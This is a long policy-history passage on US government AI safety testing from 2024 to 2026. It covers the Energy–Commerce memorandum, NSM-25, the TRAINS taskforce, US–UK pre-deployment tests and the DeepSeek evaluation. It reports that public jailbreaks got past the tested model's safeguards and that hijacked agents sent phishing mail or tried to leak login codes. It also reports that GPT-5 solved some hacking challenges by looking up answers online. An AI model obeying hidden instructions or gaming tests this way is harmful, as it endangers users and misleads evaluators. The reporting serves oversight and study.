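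Nearly every task in the memorandum is one that a department "intends to" do. A few provisions use the firmer "will". For example, laboratory staff "will participate" in joint work, and Commerce "will publicly describe" Energy as the Center's partner. The departments' commitment to credit each other is therefore worded more firmly than their commitment to test models for nuclear risks. Under a general clause, nothing in the memorandum is legally binding.

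Money is probably the biggest practical problem. Each department pays its own costs, and the memorandum transfers no funds or staff. If the Center asks a laboratory for a month of a chemist's time, Energy pays for it, and the laboratory manager has to approve taking the chemist off other work. Energy's commitments are therefore weakest when its laboratories are busiest, which could easily be when several companies are about to release models. The departments could sign a separate agreement for Commerce to pay, but Commerce would have to find the money.

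The memorandum also has no procedure for disputes. Many agreements of this kind at least require the parties to refer a disagreement to more senior officials. The coordinators could discuss a disagreement, but Fu's office did not manage the weapons laboratories and Kelly's unit was part of NIST, so a serious dispute over a classified result would have had to go to Hruby and Locascio, then to the two secretaries, and finally to the White House.

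### The case for a loose agreement

Some of these gaps were unavoidable. The statute Energy signed under forbids it to promise money that Congress has not appropriated. It also could not promise to share every classified result, because need-to-know decisions depend on the particular secret and person.

The departments also had good reasons not to settle too much in 2024. The Center was less than a year old, and no one knew which tests would work or which threats would grow fastest. A rigid division might have kept the departments for years on assignments that suited only that summer's models. The memorandum lets them add subjects by written consent and replace a coordinator by letter, whereas a statute might have taken years to pass and just as long to amend.

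Companies probably benefited too, because having one negotiator for both departments meant less work than separate talks with NIST, Energy headquarters and several laboratories. Their cooperation was voluntary, and a more elaborate agreement, with compulsory sharing between agencies, might have made them more reluctant to hand over an unreleased model.

These are strong arguments against a binding contract, but they do not explain why the departments left out a procedure for disputes or a comparison of overlapping tests. The departments could have added either in a sentence or two without making it legally binding.

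### Is the memorandum still in force?

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the White House formally notified Congress in March in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation did not end the memorandum, because both departments had signed it under statutes that remained in force.

The follow-up order was a more direct threat to the memorandum. In the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump told three advisers to review everything agencies had done "pursuant to" Biden's order. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind, as appropriate and within the law, whatever conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. The advisers could have included the memorandum in their review, since its background section cites Biden's order. But testing models for weapons risks is hard to describe as conflicting with a policy whose aims include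 national security. Neither department appears to have announced rescinding the memorandum or giving notice to leave it.

The people and offices did change. Kelly left the Center in early February 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Energy kept Fu's office for a time. After the 2024 election, Fu had told Latitude Media that it grew out of an AI office created during Trump's first term, a reasonable argument for keeping it. In November 2025, Energy renamed it the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps, according to McKenzie's *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization* (2025). New people also hold Richmond's and Locascio's old posts. None of this ends the agreement either, because the parties are the departments, but it is unclear who, if anyone, now holds the coordination meetings.

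There is little direct evidence that anyone still uses the memorandum. *Under the NIST, the DOE and DOC Partner to Strengthen AI Safety* (Werner, 2024), a post on an AI-auditing company's blog, has an update dated September 2025 reporting that the departments had begun sharing testbeds and running joint red-team exercises under the memorandum. This would show that the memorandum is still in use, but it has not been confirmed. In August 2026 the trade publication ExecutiveGov described the memorandum in the present tense, but it still called the Center the AI Safety Institute, a name Commerce had dropped 14 months earlier. The description may therefore come from the 2024 announcement.

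NIST announced in August 2026 that it had signed a memorandum with Energy's Office of Science about using AI for research, as part of the White House's Genesis Mission. The announcement did not mention the 2024 agreement or safety tests. There is little reason to think that the new memorandum replaced the old one, since it has a different purpose and the NNSA is not a party to it.

The memorandum probably remains formally in force, but the departments' cooperation probably no longer depends on it. They still work together through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the Center chairs and which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. That month ExecutiveGov reported that the Center's latest agreements with AI companies supported classified testing and let evaluators from other agencies take part through the taskforce.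 Commerce was still negotiating access that other agencies could use, much as the departments had planned in 2024. If either department gave 30 days' notice to end the memorandum, Energy's evaluators could probably continue their work under those agreements.

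## October 2024 to January 2025: a presidential memorandum and a joint taskforce

The memorandum of understanding (MOU) that Energy and Commerce signed in August 2024 named no lead for classified tests of a model's hacking ability. President Biden filled that gap on 24 October, when he signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). It divided AI testing mainly among the US AI Safety Institute (AISI, hereafter "the Center") at Commerce, the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency (NSA). Unlike the MOU, NSM-25 was binding on the agencies. In November the Center set up a taskforce to test models jointly with the other two agencies and several more.

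### How Biden divided the testing

Section 3.3 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, contains the assignments for testing companies' models. Much of the memorandum concerns the armed forces' and intelligence agencies' own use of AI.

| Task | Agency | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to run rapid classified cyber tests | NSA, through its AI Security Center | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
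| Seek to be able to run rapid nuclear and radiological tests | Energy, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | The Center | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Issue guidance for developers, and develop or recommend ways to measure general abilities such as mathematics and coding | The Center | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
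| Complete initial nuclear and radiological tests of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it | Energy | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Plan future classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the Center | 210 days (22 May 2025) |
| Start a pilot project able to run those classified tests | Energy | 270 days (21 July 2025) |
| Send the president a first annual report on test results | The Center and Energy, separately | 270 days (21 July 2025) |

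Biden made the Center the government's main contact for AI developers and its lead for voluntary, unclassified testing of models before release. The Center was to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and a model's ability to act on its own. Energy led the work on nuclear risk. Where appropriate, the Center was also to look at privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. Carrying out the instruction to test two models depended on companies' cooperation, because Biden gave no agency the power to demand a model.

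The NSA was to test how far a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. It had to coordinate with the Center, but the tests would be classified.

NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency within Energy, got the most detailed instructions. It was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. It had to have automated tests, keep them up to date, and provide an interface for people to red-team models. It also had to arrange, technically and legally, for companies' models to be moved to these facilities quickly and securely. NNSA would test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training on selected material) or other changes that might make them more capable.

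Biden required Energy, Homeland Security and the Center to write a joint plan for classified chemical and biological tests, in consultation with the Defense Department, but named no single lead. Homeland Security would supply information about threats. The planners had to consider how to prevent anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development. This was sensible because the United States has renounced biological weapons by treaty, and other countries might be suspicious of a secret laboratory project on how AI could help make them.

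The annual reports were to reach the president through the national security adviser. The Center had to summarise what testers had found and say whether it thought any fixes were necessary and whether they had worked. Energy had to say whether it recommended corrective action based on its findings, including steps to protect Restricted Data. Both had to judge whether their own testing methods were good enough. Biden did not require either agency to publish its report.

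Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025.

### What changed from the August agreement

Biden confirmed most of what the two departments had already agreed. As before, the Center led unclassified testing outside the nuclear field, Energy led nuclear and radiological testing, and companies dealt mainly with Commerce. When the departments announced their MOU, six days after Biden signed NSM-25, its main terms were already presidential policy.

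The largest addition was the NSA, which had not signed the MOU. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so by naming it Biden also brought that department into an arrangement that had involved two civilian departments.

He also set a firmer rule on sharing results than the MOU, under which Energy and Commerce would share red-teaming results "as appropriate". NSM-25 required every agency that ran or paid for AI safety tests to give the Center the results within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules on classified information. On paper, the Center would therefore receive more of the government's test results than anyone else, though the exception for classified information could cover many of the most important ones.

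If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the Center would normally tell the developer and pass on recommendations. In the earlier example of the invented company Brackwater, the Center would normally tell the company about the finding, but it would still be unclear how much of a classified result the Center could explain. The MOU also had no terms for sending a copy of a model to a weapons laboratory, a gap that NNSA addressed in its work on moving models to its facilities.

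Biden was more cautious about classified chemical and biological tests than the departments had been. Under the MOU, Energy performs these tests, while NSM-25 mostly calls for planning them and trying them out. Energy may have been less ready than the MOU implied.

Biden named no lead for classified tests of autonomy or loss of control, and he assigned the work in section 3.3 without providing money for it. Agencies could still test AI they were considering buying, and the Center had no role in judging whether a system was fit for military or intelligence use.

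### The first joint tests with Britain

The Center had already tested a frontier model when Biden signed the memorandum. Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, after the Center and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) had both tested it. The two institutes published their findings on 19 November. It was the first time they had shared results from testing the same model before release, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). On 18 December they published a second set, on OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both companies saw initial findings before releasing their models.

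In the joint testing, the US and UK institutes each ran their own tests and helped each other improve the methods and interpret the results. According to the US AISI and UK AISI (2024) technical report on Sonnet, staff first ran a set of practice tasks and read through the results for problems, such as badly worded instructions, that might be making the model look weaker than it was. They fixed these problems and then ran the full tests.

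For many tasks, the institutes turned the model into an agent by connecting it to software tools. Their program sent the model a task and a description of tools such as a command line and a file editor. The model generated a command, the program ran it in an isolated environment and sent back the output, and this repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

The main scores are below, with the best comparison model's score in brackets. All except o1's score on the British hacking tasks come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

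| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the most that humans had achieved | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

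The hacking challenges came from public competitions in which players break into a system or a file to find a hidden piece of text. Human teams had solved some in under ten minutes and others only after many hours. In the o1 test, the Center gave each model ten attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. On that measure, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including three cryptography problems that no comparison model solved. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 35%, compared with 30% for the best comparison model.

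These differences are small for a set of 40 challenges. The standard error of o1's 45% is about eight percentage points. Scores from the two months are also hard to compare. Sonnet averaged 57% on the machine-learning tasks in November, but the best of o1's comparison models, which included Sonnet, averaged only 49% in December. The Center may have changed its setup or may not have run Sonnet on every test.

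One published figure is also wrong. NIST's summary gives o1's score on the British apprentice-level tasks as 36%, but the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, the same as the best comparison model. The lower figure may have been carried over from the Sonnet summary, where it also appears.

In biology, the Center used multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks. Sonnet scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from scientific papers. With bioinformatics software, Sonnet beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 scored about the same as the comparison models, and the software helped it too. The British institute ran its own biology tests but withheld the results.

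The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet, possibly because the o1 they received did not yet have all of its planned safeguards. The Center tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and most of them worked. The British institute added some of its own and also routinely got past the safeguards. The o1 they tested had trouble using tools, so the institutes added ways for it to recover from errors. They warned that a better-prepared version might score higher.

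Neither report includes a verdict on whether the model was safe to release, and both include a disclaimer making that clear. The published tests covered far fewer risks than the government had listed. They included no nuclear, radiological or chemical tests, although Biden had put chemical weapons on the Center's own list. They did not directly test whether a model would escape human control, though the tasks on improving AI models are relevant to that question. The biology questions were public and unclassified, so the scores could not show whether a model knew something that only a weapons specialist would recognise as dangerous. Government specialists may have run further tests in secret, but nothing in the two reports suggests that they did.

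The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest as measurements of AI. In July 2026 the two institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only on cyber tasks. One task was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

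### The TRAINS taskforce

The day after publishing the Sonnet results, the Center announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, with itself as chair. Biden had not asked for a taskforce in section 3.3, but the Center presented it as a way to carry out NSM-25. The founding members from outside Commerce were:

- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
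- the Department of Energy, with ten of the 17 national laboratories
- Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency

The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten laboratories, which include all three that design nuclear weapons. One of them, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, the head of its generative AI investment. Baweja told PNNL (2024) that the taskforce was a chance for AI safety experts to evaluate models before release.

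The members planned to work on nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber threats, and on critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The MOU had not assigned infrastructure to either department, so the taskforce gave Energy's power grid experts an obvious place to contribute.

The announcement only outlines how a joint test would work. Members would contribute experts, equipment and other resources, and would work together to write new tests and benchmarks, assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises. Combined with NSM-25, this suggests the following sequence. The Center would get access to a model from its developer and lead the unclassified tests, with specialists from other agencies helping to write questions and interpret answers. The NSA and NNSA would run classified tests on their own systems and report back within 30 days, as far as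 secrecy allowed. The Center would then tell the company about any serious danger.

In the o1 evaluation, cyber experts from the NSA and CISA read records of the model's attempts at the hacking challenges. They gave opinions on how hard and realistic the challenges were, and on what the model's strengths and weaknesses would mean in real operations. Experts from NIH and Homeland Security helped with biology. All of these agencies were in TRAINS, but the institutes did not credit the taskforce or name Energy among the helpers. The test therefore showed that the Center could borrow people from other agencies for unclassified work, but it gave no evidence that the classified half of the sequence worked.

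TRAINS has since grown, though it is unclear by how much. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed only the Center, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, the NSA and NIH as members. In May 2026, NIST updated its original announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and said that more than ten agencies were participating. It did not name any new members. Several may have joined that spring, or NIST may have started counting bodies such as CISA separately.

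There is little public information about what the taskforce has tested. In May 2026 the Center reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supplied versions with weakened or removed safeguards, and evaluators from across the government could take part and regularly gave feedback through TRAINS. NIST did not say how many of these evaluations involved the taskforce, which models its members had examined, or whether any company had changed a model as a result. The taskforce clearly serves as a channel for expert advice, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it also runs its own tests.

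### The end of NSM-25

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office but left NSM-25 in force for another 16 months, even though it took its basic definitions from the revoked order. The follow-up review of actions taken under that order could also have covered NSM-25, because Biden had written the memorandum to fulfil one of the order's instructions.

On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he addressed to the energy secretary and 14 other officials but not to the commerce secretary. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected mainly to the loss of the framework that had accompanied NSM-25. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the framework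 had banned some government uses of AI and required extra checks on others, and that Trump had not replaced it with a comparable one.

The more immediate loss for the Center was that other agencies no longer had to give it their test results within 30 days. TRAINS could continue without NSM-25, because agencies can cooperate without a presidential order.

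## 2025 and 2026: the renamed Commerce center and the rest of NIST

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (hereafter "the Center"). Biden's memorandum NSM-25 and the Energy–Commerce agreement of August 2024 were still in force and assigned the Center a share of the government's AI testing, but Lutnick gave it a new mission in a press statement listing six tasks. He kept most of the testing, left out several older duties and added work on foreign models and foreign regulation.

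### The old mission and the new one

No law ever gave the Center a single founding mission statement, so the middle column below combines Commerce's 2023 announcement, the agreement with Energy and NSM-25. The right-hand column is based on the Commerce Department's statement.

| Subject | Before June 2025 | Lutnick's list |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Main government contact; voluntary agreements | The same |
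| Unclassified tests | Cyber, biology, chemical weapons, autonomy | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Standards | Methods for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content | Security guidelines and voluntary standards |
| Effects on society | Privacy, discrimination and free expression, where appropriate | Absent |
| Foreign models | No specific task | Capabilities, adoption, security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence |
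| Other countries | Joint work with allies | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology; seek US dominance of AI standards |
| Other agencies | Separate tasks for Energy, the National Security Agency and others | Coordinate with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and intelligence agencies |

Lutnick complained that officials had long used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The Center had never had the power to censor or regulate. The change was mostly in its purpose. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that the aims were to reduce the risks of models and to watermark AI-generated content so that people could recognise it. Lutnick's statement uses the word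 "safety" only when giving the old name.

The most important omission was autonomy. A secretary cannot cancel a presidential memorandum, so the Center was still formally required to test for autonomy until Trump rescinded NSM-25 a year later, but the subject seems to have lost priority. NIST's December 2025 recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, lists capability evaluations in cyber, chemistry and biology, along with red-teaming of AI agents, but does not mention loss of human control.

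Joint work with allies continued, although Lutnick had left it out. The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, also dropped "safety" from its name and has since published a list of practices and open questions for measuring AI, according to NIST.

Foreign models were new to the mission, but the Center had reportedly tested one already. A former State Department official who had led that department's AI diplomacy wrote in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that the Center tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, within a week of its release in January 2025. According to the official, the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders were indecisive. If that account is right, the Center could already test foreign models, and Lutnick's list mattered more for what it allowed the Center to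 publish.

Energy was one of five partners on the list but had no subject of its own. Lutnick did not mention the 2024 agreement. He also did not claim nuclear or radiological testing for the Center, so his statement was compatible with Energy leading both.

### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. It covers 30 topics, from power grids to deepfakes, and recommends actions under each one, often naming the agencies to carry them out. The recommendations have less legal force than an executive order, though agencies that answer to the president have good reason to follow them.

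The Center counts 17 tasks for itself. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), names the Center in 17 recommended actions, but one of them appears twice verbatim. The table shows the main testing tasks for the Center and for Energy.

| Task | The Center | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks | Leads | Not named |
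| Test rival countries' models for backdoors, other flaws and foreign influence | Leads | Not named |
| Publish tests of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | Leads | Not named |
| Build and update national security tests | Works with "national security agencies" | Not named |
| Hold at least two meetings a year on testing methods | Hosts | Not named |
| Collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Takes part | Takes part |
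| Run a hackathon to find flaws in AI systems | Takes part | Takes part |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | Takes part | Takes part |
| Develop the science of measuring AI | Not named, but NIST shares the lead | Shares the lead |
| Build testbeds for trying out AI in realistic settings | Not named | Works with the National Science Foundation |
| Provide secure computing for restricted federal data | Not named | Works with the National Science Foundation |

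The Center also got supporting roles in other agencies' projects. It was to help the Defense Department's research agency make AI models easier to understand and control, help write security standards for data centers that handle secrets, and advise on a standard for intelligence agencies' use of AI. With the Defense and Homeland Security departments, it was to help US developers protect their models from hackers and insiders. Most of Energy's remaining tasks, such as automated laboratories, scientific training and faster environmental permits, had little to do with dangerous models.

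The first row of the table appears to conflict with the earlier division of work. The White House put the Center in charge of testing for national security risks, including those from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, "in collaboration with other agencies with relevant expertise". For nuclear weapons, the agency with that expertise can only be Energy. Taken literally, the assignment also gives the Center the lead in testing for nuclear risks, a job that both NSM-25 and the 2024 agreement had given to Energy. This probably made no practical difference, because NSM-25 had more authority and the Center was not equipped to do the work.

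The plan was also less clear about what should happen after testing than about who should do it. None of the tasks it gave the Center included deciding whether a company could release a model.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 the Center published a 69-page evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It was the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek with leading US models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

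The Center tested DeepSeek's R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these four, only gpt-oss is open-weight, like DeepSeek's models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the Center used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and the Center had built others with universities and other federal agencies. Ticong (2025) explained in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that staff ran DeepSeek's models on local machines instead of through the company's online service. The results therefore don't reflect any filters that DeepSeek adds online.

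The scores below are percentages of tasks solved. They come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a later evaluation of another Chinese model. That evaluation does not include GPT-5-mini.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
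| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

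Lutnick summarized the results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This was true of hacking, where GPT-5 solved 84% more Cybench challenges than DeepSeek's V3.1. In general knowledge, V3.1 trailed the best US model by only about one percentage point. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, the only open-weight US model in the comparison, on six of eight benchmarks. DeepSeek therefore often performed better for a company that wanted a model it could download and run itself.

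GPT-5-mini matched DeepSeek V3.1's performance at a 35% lower cost on average, although DeepSeek's list prices were lower. The Center measured the cost of finishing a task, and Ticong attributed DeepSeek's higher cost to retries and extra steps.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In a hijacking test, evaluators give an agent an ordinary job, such as sorting email, and hide a malicious instruction in the material it must read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instruction as agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or passed on passwords. In one test, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of attempts, compared with 4% for US models, according to Ticong. When the Center used a common jailbreak on openly malicious requests, R1-0528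 complied with 94% of them and the US models with 8%.

The Center wrote its own test for Chinese government propaganda, since no standard one existed. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the US models did, though the rates were low. On one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for US models. Use of DeepSeek was still growing, with downloads from model-sharing sites up nearly 1,000% since January.

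### Criticism of the method

Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who write about open-weight models, compared the Center's scores with other published results in *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (2025). They found that DeepSeek's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and a third knowledge test were close to the company's own figures, but that the SWE-bench scores were far off. SWE-bench scores depend heavily on the software that connects a model to its tools, so a poor setup can lower a model's score. The Center's setup seems to have lowered the scores of both companies' models about equally, so the ranking was probably still sound. DeepSeek had reported 66% for V3.1 and OpenAI about 75% for GPT-5, and the Center's scores were 11 to 12 percentage points lower for each.

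According to NIST, the Center later read through records of its tests and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench challenge by looking up the answer online. It found none for DeepSeek's R1 models. Cybench has 40 challenges, so removing three complete solutions would lower GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 points, and its lead over DeepSeek's V3.1 was more than 33 points.

The angriest response came from Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with their safeguards removed. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Some of the objections are fair. Outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks, and the Center did not test US models for American bias. Hartford also pointed out that the Center had found no backdoor or spyware in the models, and that someone who runs them on their own computer sends nothing to China.

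Other objections are weaker. Hartford complained that the Center had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, but gpt-oss was one. Adding Meta's Llama or the French company Mistral's models would still have made the comparison more useful. There is also a good reason to keep tests private, because developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or by accident. Running a model on one's own computer does not protect against hijacking, since an agent there can still obey a malicious email.

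The results were also out of date almost immediately, because DeepSeek released an experimental V3.2 the same week, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) noted. Politicians still used them. Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and Republican Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that the report should help a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The evidence better supports a more modest warning that anyone who builds an agent on these models has to add protection against hijacking.

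The Center kept testing Chinese models, and its methods improved. In December 2025 it reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading US models. For a 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Center first reproduced one of the developer's own scores to rule out errors in the Center's setup, according to NIST. This check would have answered part of Lambert and Brand's criticism.

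### Who does what inside NIST

Most of NIST's AI work outside the Center belongs to the Information Technology Laboratory, NIST's long-standing computing division. Lutnick told the Center to work with the laboratory on voluntary standards, and NIST (2026) presented the two side by side in slides from March 2026. The Center's five focus areas were adoption of AI in the US economy, adoption of US AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries. Testing for dangerous capabilities was not a separate focus area, though several of the five depend on it.

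| Work | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Tests of frontier models, US and foreign | The Center |
| Voluntary agreements with AI developers | The Center |
| AI 800 series of guidance | The Center |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Other parts of NIST |
| General research on measurement | Mainly other parts of NIST |
| AI Technology Evaluation | Information Technology Laboratory |

Unlike the Center, NIST's voluntary framework has a basis in statute. In the Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

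The AI 800 series, the Center's own guidance, began in July 2024 with the draft on preventing misuse of powerful models. AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. A score of 45% on 40 hacking tasks, for instance, can describe how a model did on those tasks or predict how it would do on similar ones, and the prediction is much less certain. AI 800-4 covers the difficulties of monitoring AI systems already in use.

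The laboratory's newest project is the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testing platform that NIST (2026) announced on 27 July 2026. A data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model, which NIST runs on the hidden data and scores. Model developers never get the data, so they cannot train on it. The data provider learns which models perform the task best, and the model provider learns how its model compares with others.

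AITE's first three tasks test how well models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described AITE as focused on safety analysis, but these tasks have little to do with dangerous models. They measure how useful a model is, whereas a high score on one of the Center's weapons tests may mean that a model is more dangerous.

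The boundary is less clear in guidance and measurement research. AI 800-3 is measurement research, though it comes from the Center. Outside the AI 800 series, NIST has published a draft of AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations to design their own AI tests, and took comments on it until 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The overlap predates the Center's new name. NIST released Dioptra, free software for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system, on the same day in 2024 that the Center's misuse draft came out. But this overlap is easier to manage than the one with Energy, because NIST's director runs both sides and can move projects between them.

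### An agreement with the government's buyer

On 18 March 2026 the Center announced its memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing arm. The MOU concerns USAi, which GSA describes as a secure platform where government employees can try AI models before their agencies decide what to buy. USAi's tools include chat, code generation and document summaries.

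The Center will help GSA decide whether a model is good and secure enough for a particular use. It will choose benchmarks, interpret the results and do hands-on testing, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists two planned products: guidelines for assessing a system before an agency starts using it, and tools for measuring how well it works afterwards. Both would help carry out the Action Plan's instruction to publish guidance for agencies that run their own tests.

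The Center's agreement with GSA is simpler than the one with Energy. Energy and Commerce both test models, so they had to divide subjects, secrets and access to companies. GSA needs advice and the Center supplies it, so the two have less reason to argue over who leads. Most of the work can also stay unclassified.

GSA also has direct commercial leverage over AI companies, which neither the Center nor Energy has. A developer can ignore the Center's advice on safeguards without breaking any law, but it may lose government customers if its model does badly in tests for USAi. That pressure applies only to companies that want to sell to the government, and mostly to qualities that a buyer cares about. An agency choosing software to summarise documents has little reason to ask whether the same model could help someone make nerve gas. NIST also did not announce a minimum score, so agencies can still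 buy a model that tests poorly.

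## 2024 to 2026: weapons-related testing and the Genesis Mission at the Energy Department

The Department of Energy has published far less about its AI tests than Commerce has. Energy has released almost no scores, while NIST's testing unit, called the US AI Safety Institute when this work began (hereafter "the Center"), has released long tables of them. Energy's two best-documented projects are a nuclear one with Anthropic and a biological one with OpenAI. Much of the public information about them comes from the companies.

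### Nuclear red-teaming with Anthropic

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Its testers wanted to know whether someone could misuse the model to help develop a nuclear weapon, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot was to run through February 2025 and also cover the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

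NNSA ran the tests in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic had worked with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for it. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment. The arrangement avoids much of the difficulty with Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, because the questions and answers stay on protected machines. Outsiders cannot learn how Claude performed because Anthropic did not disclose the findings, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

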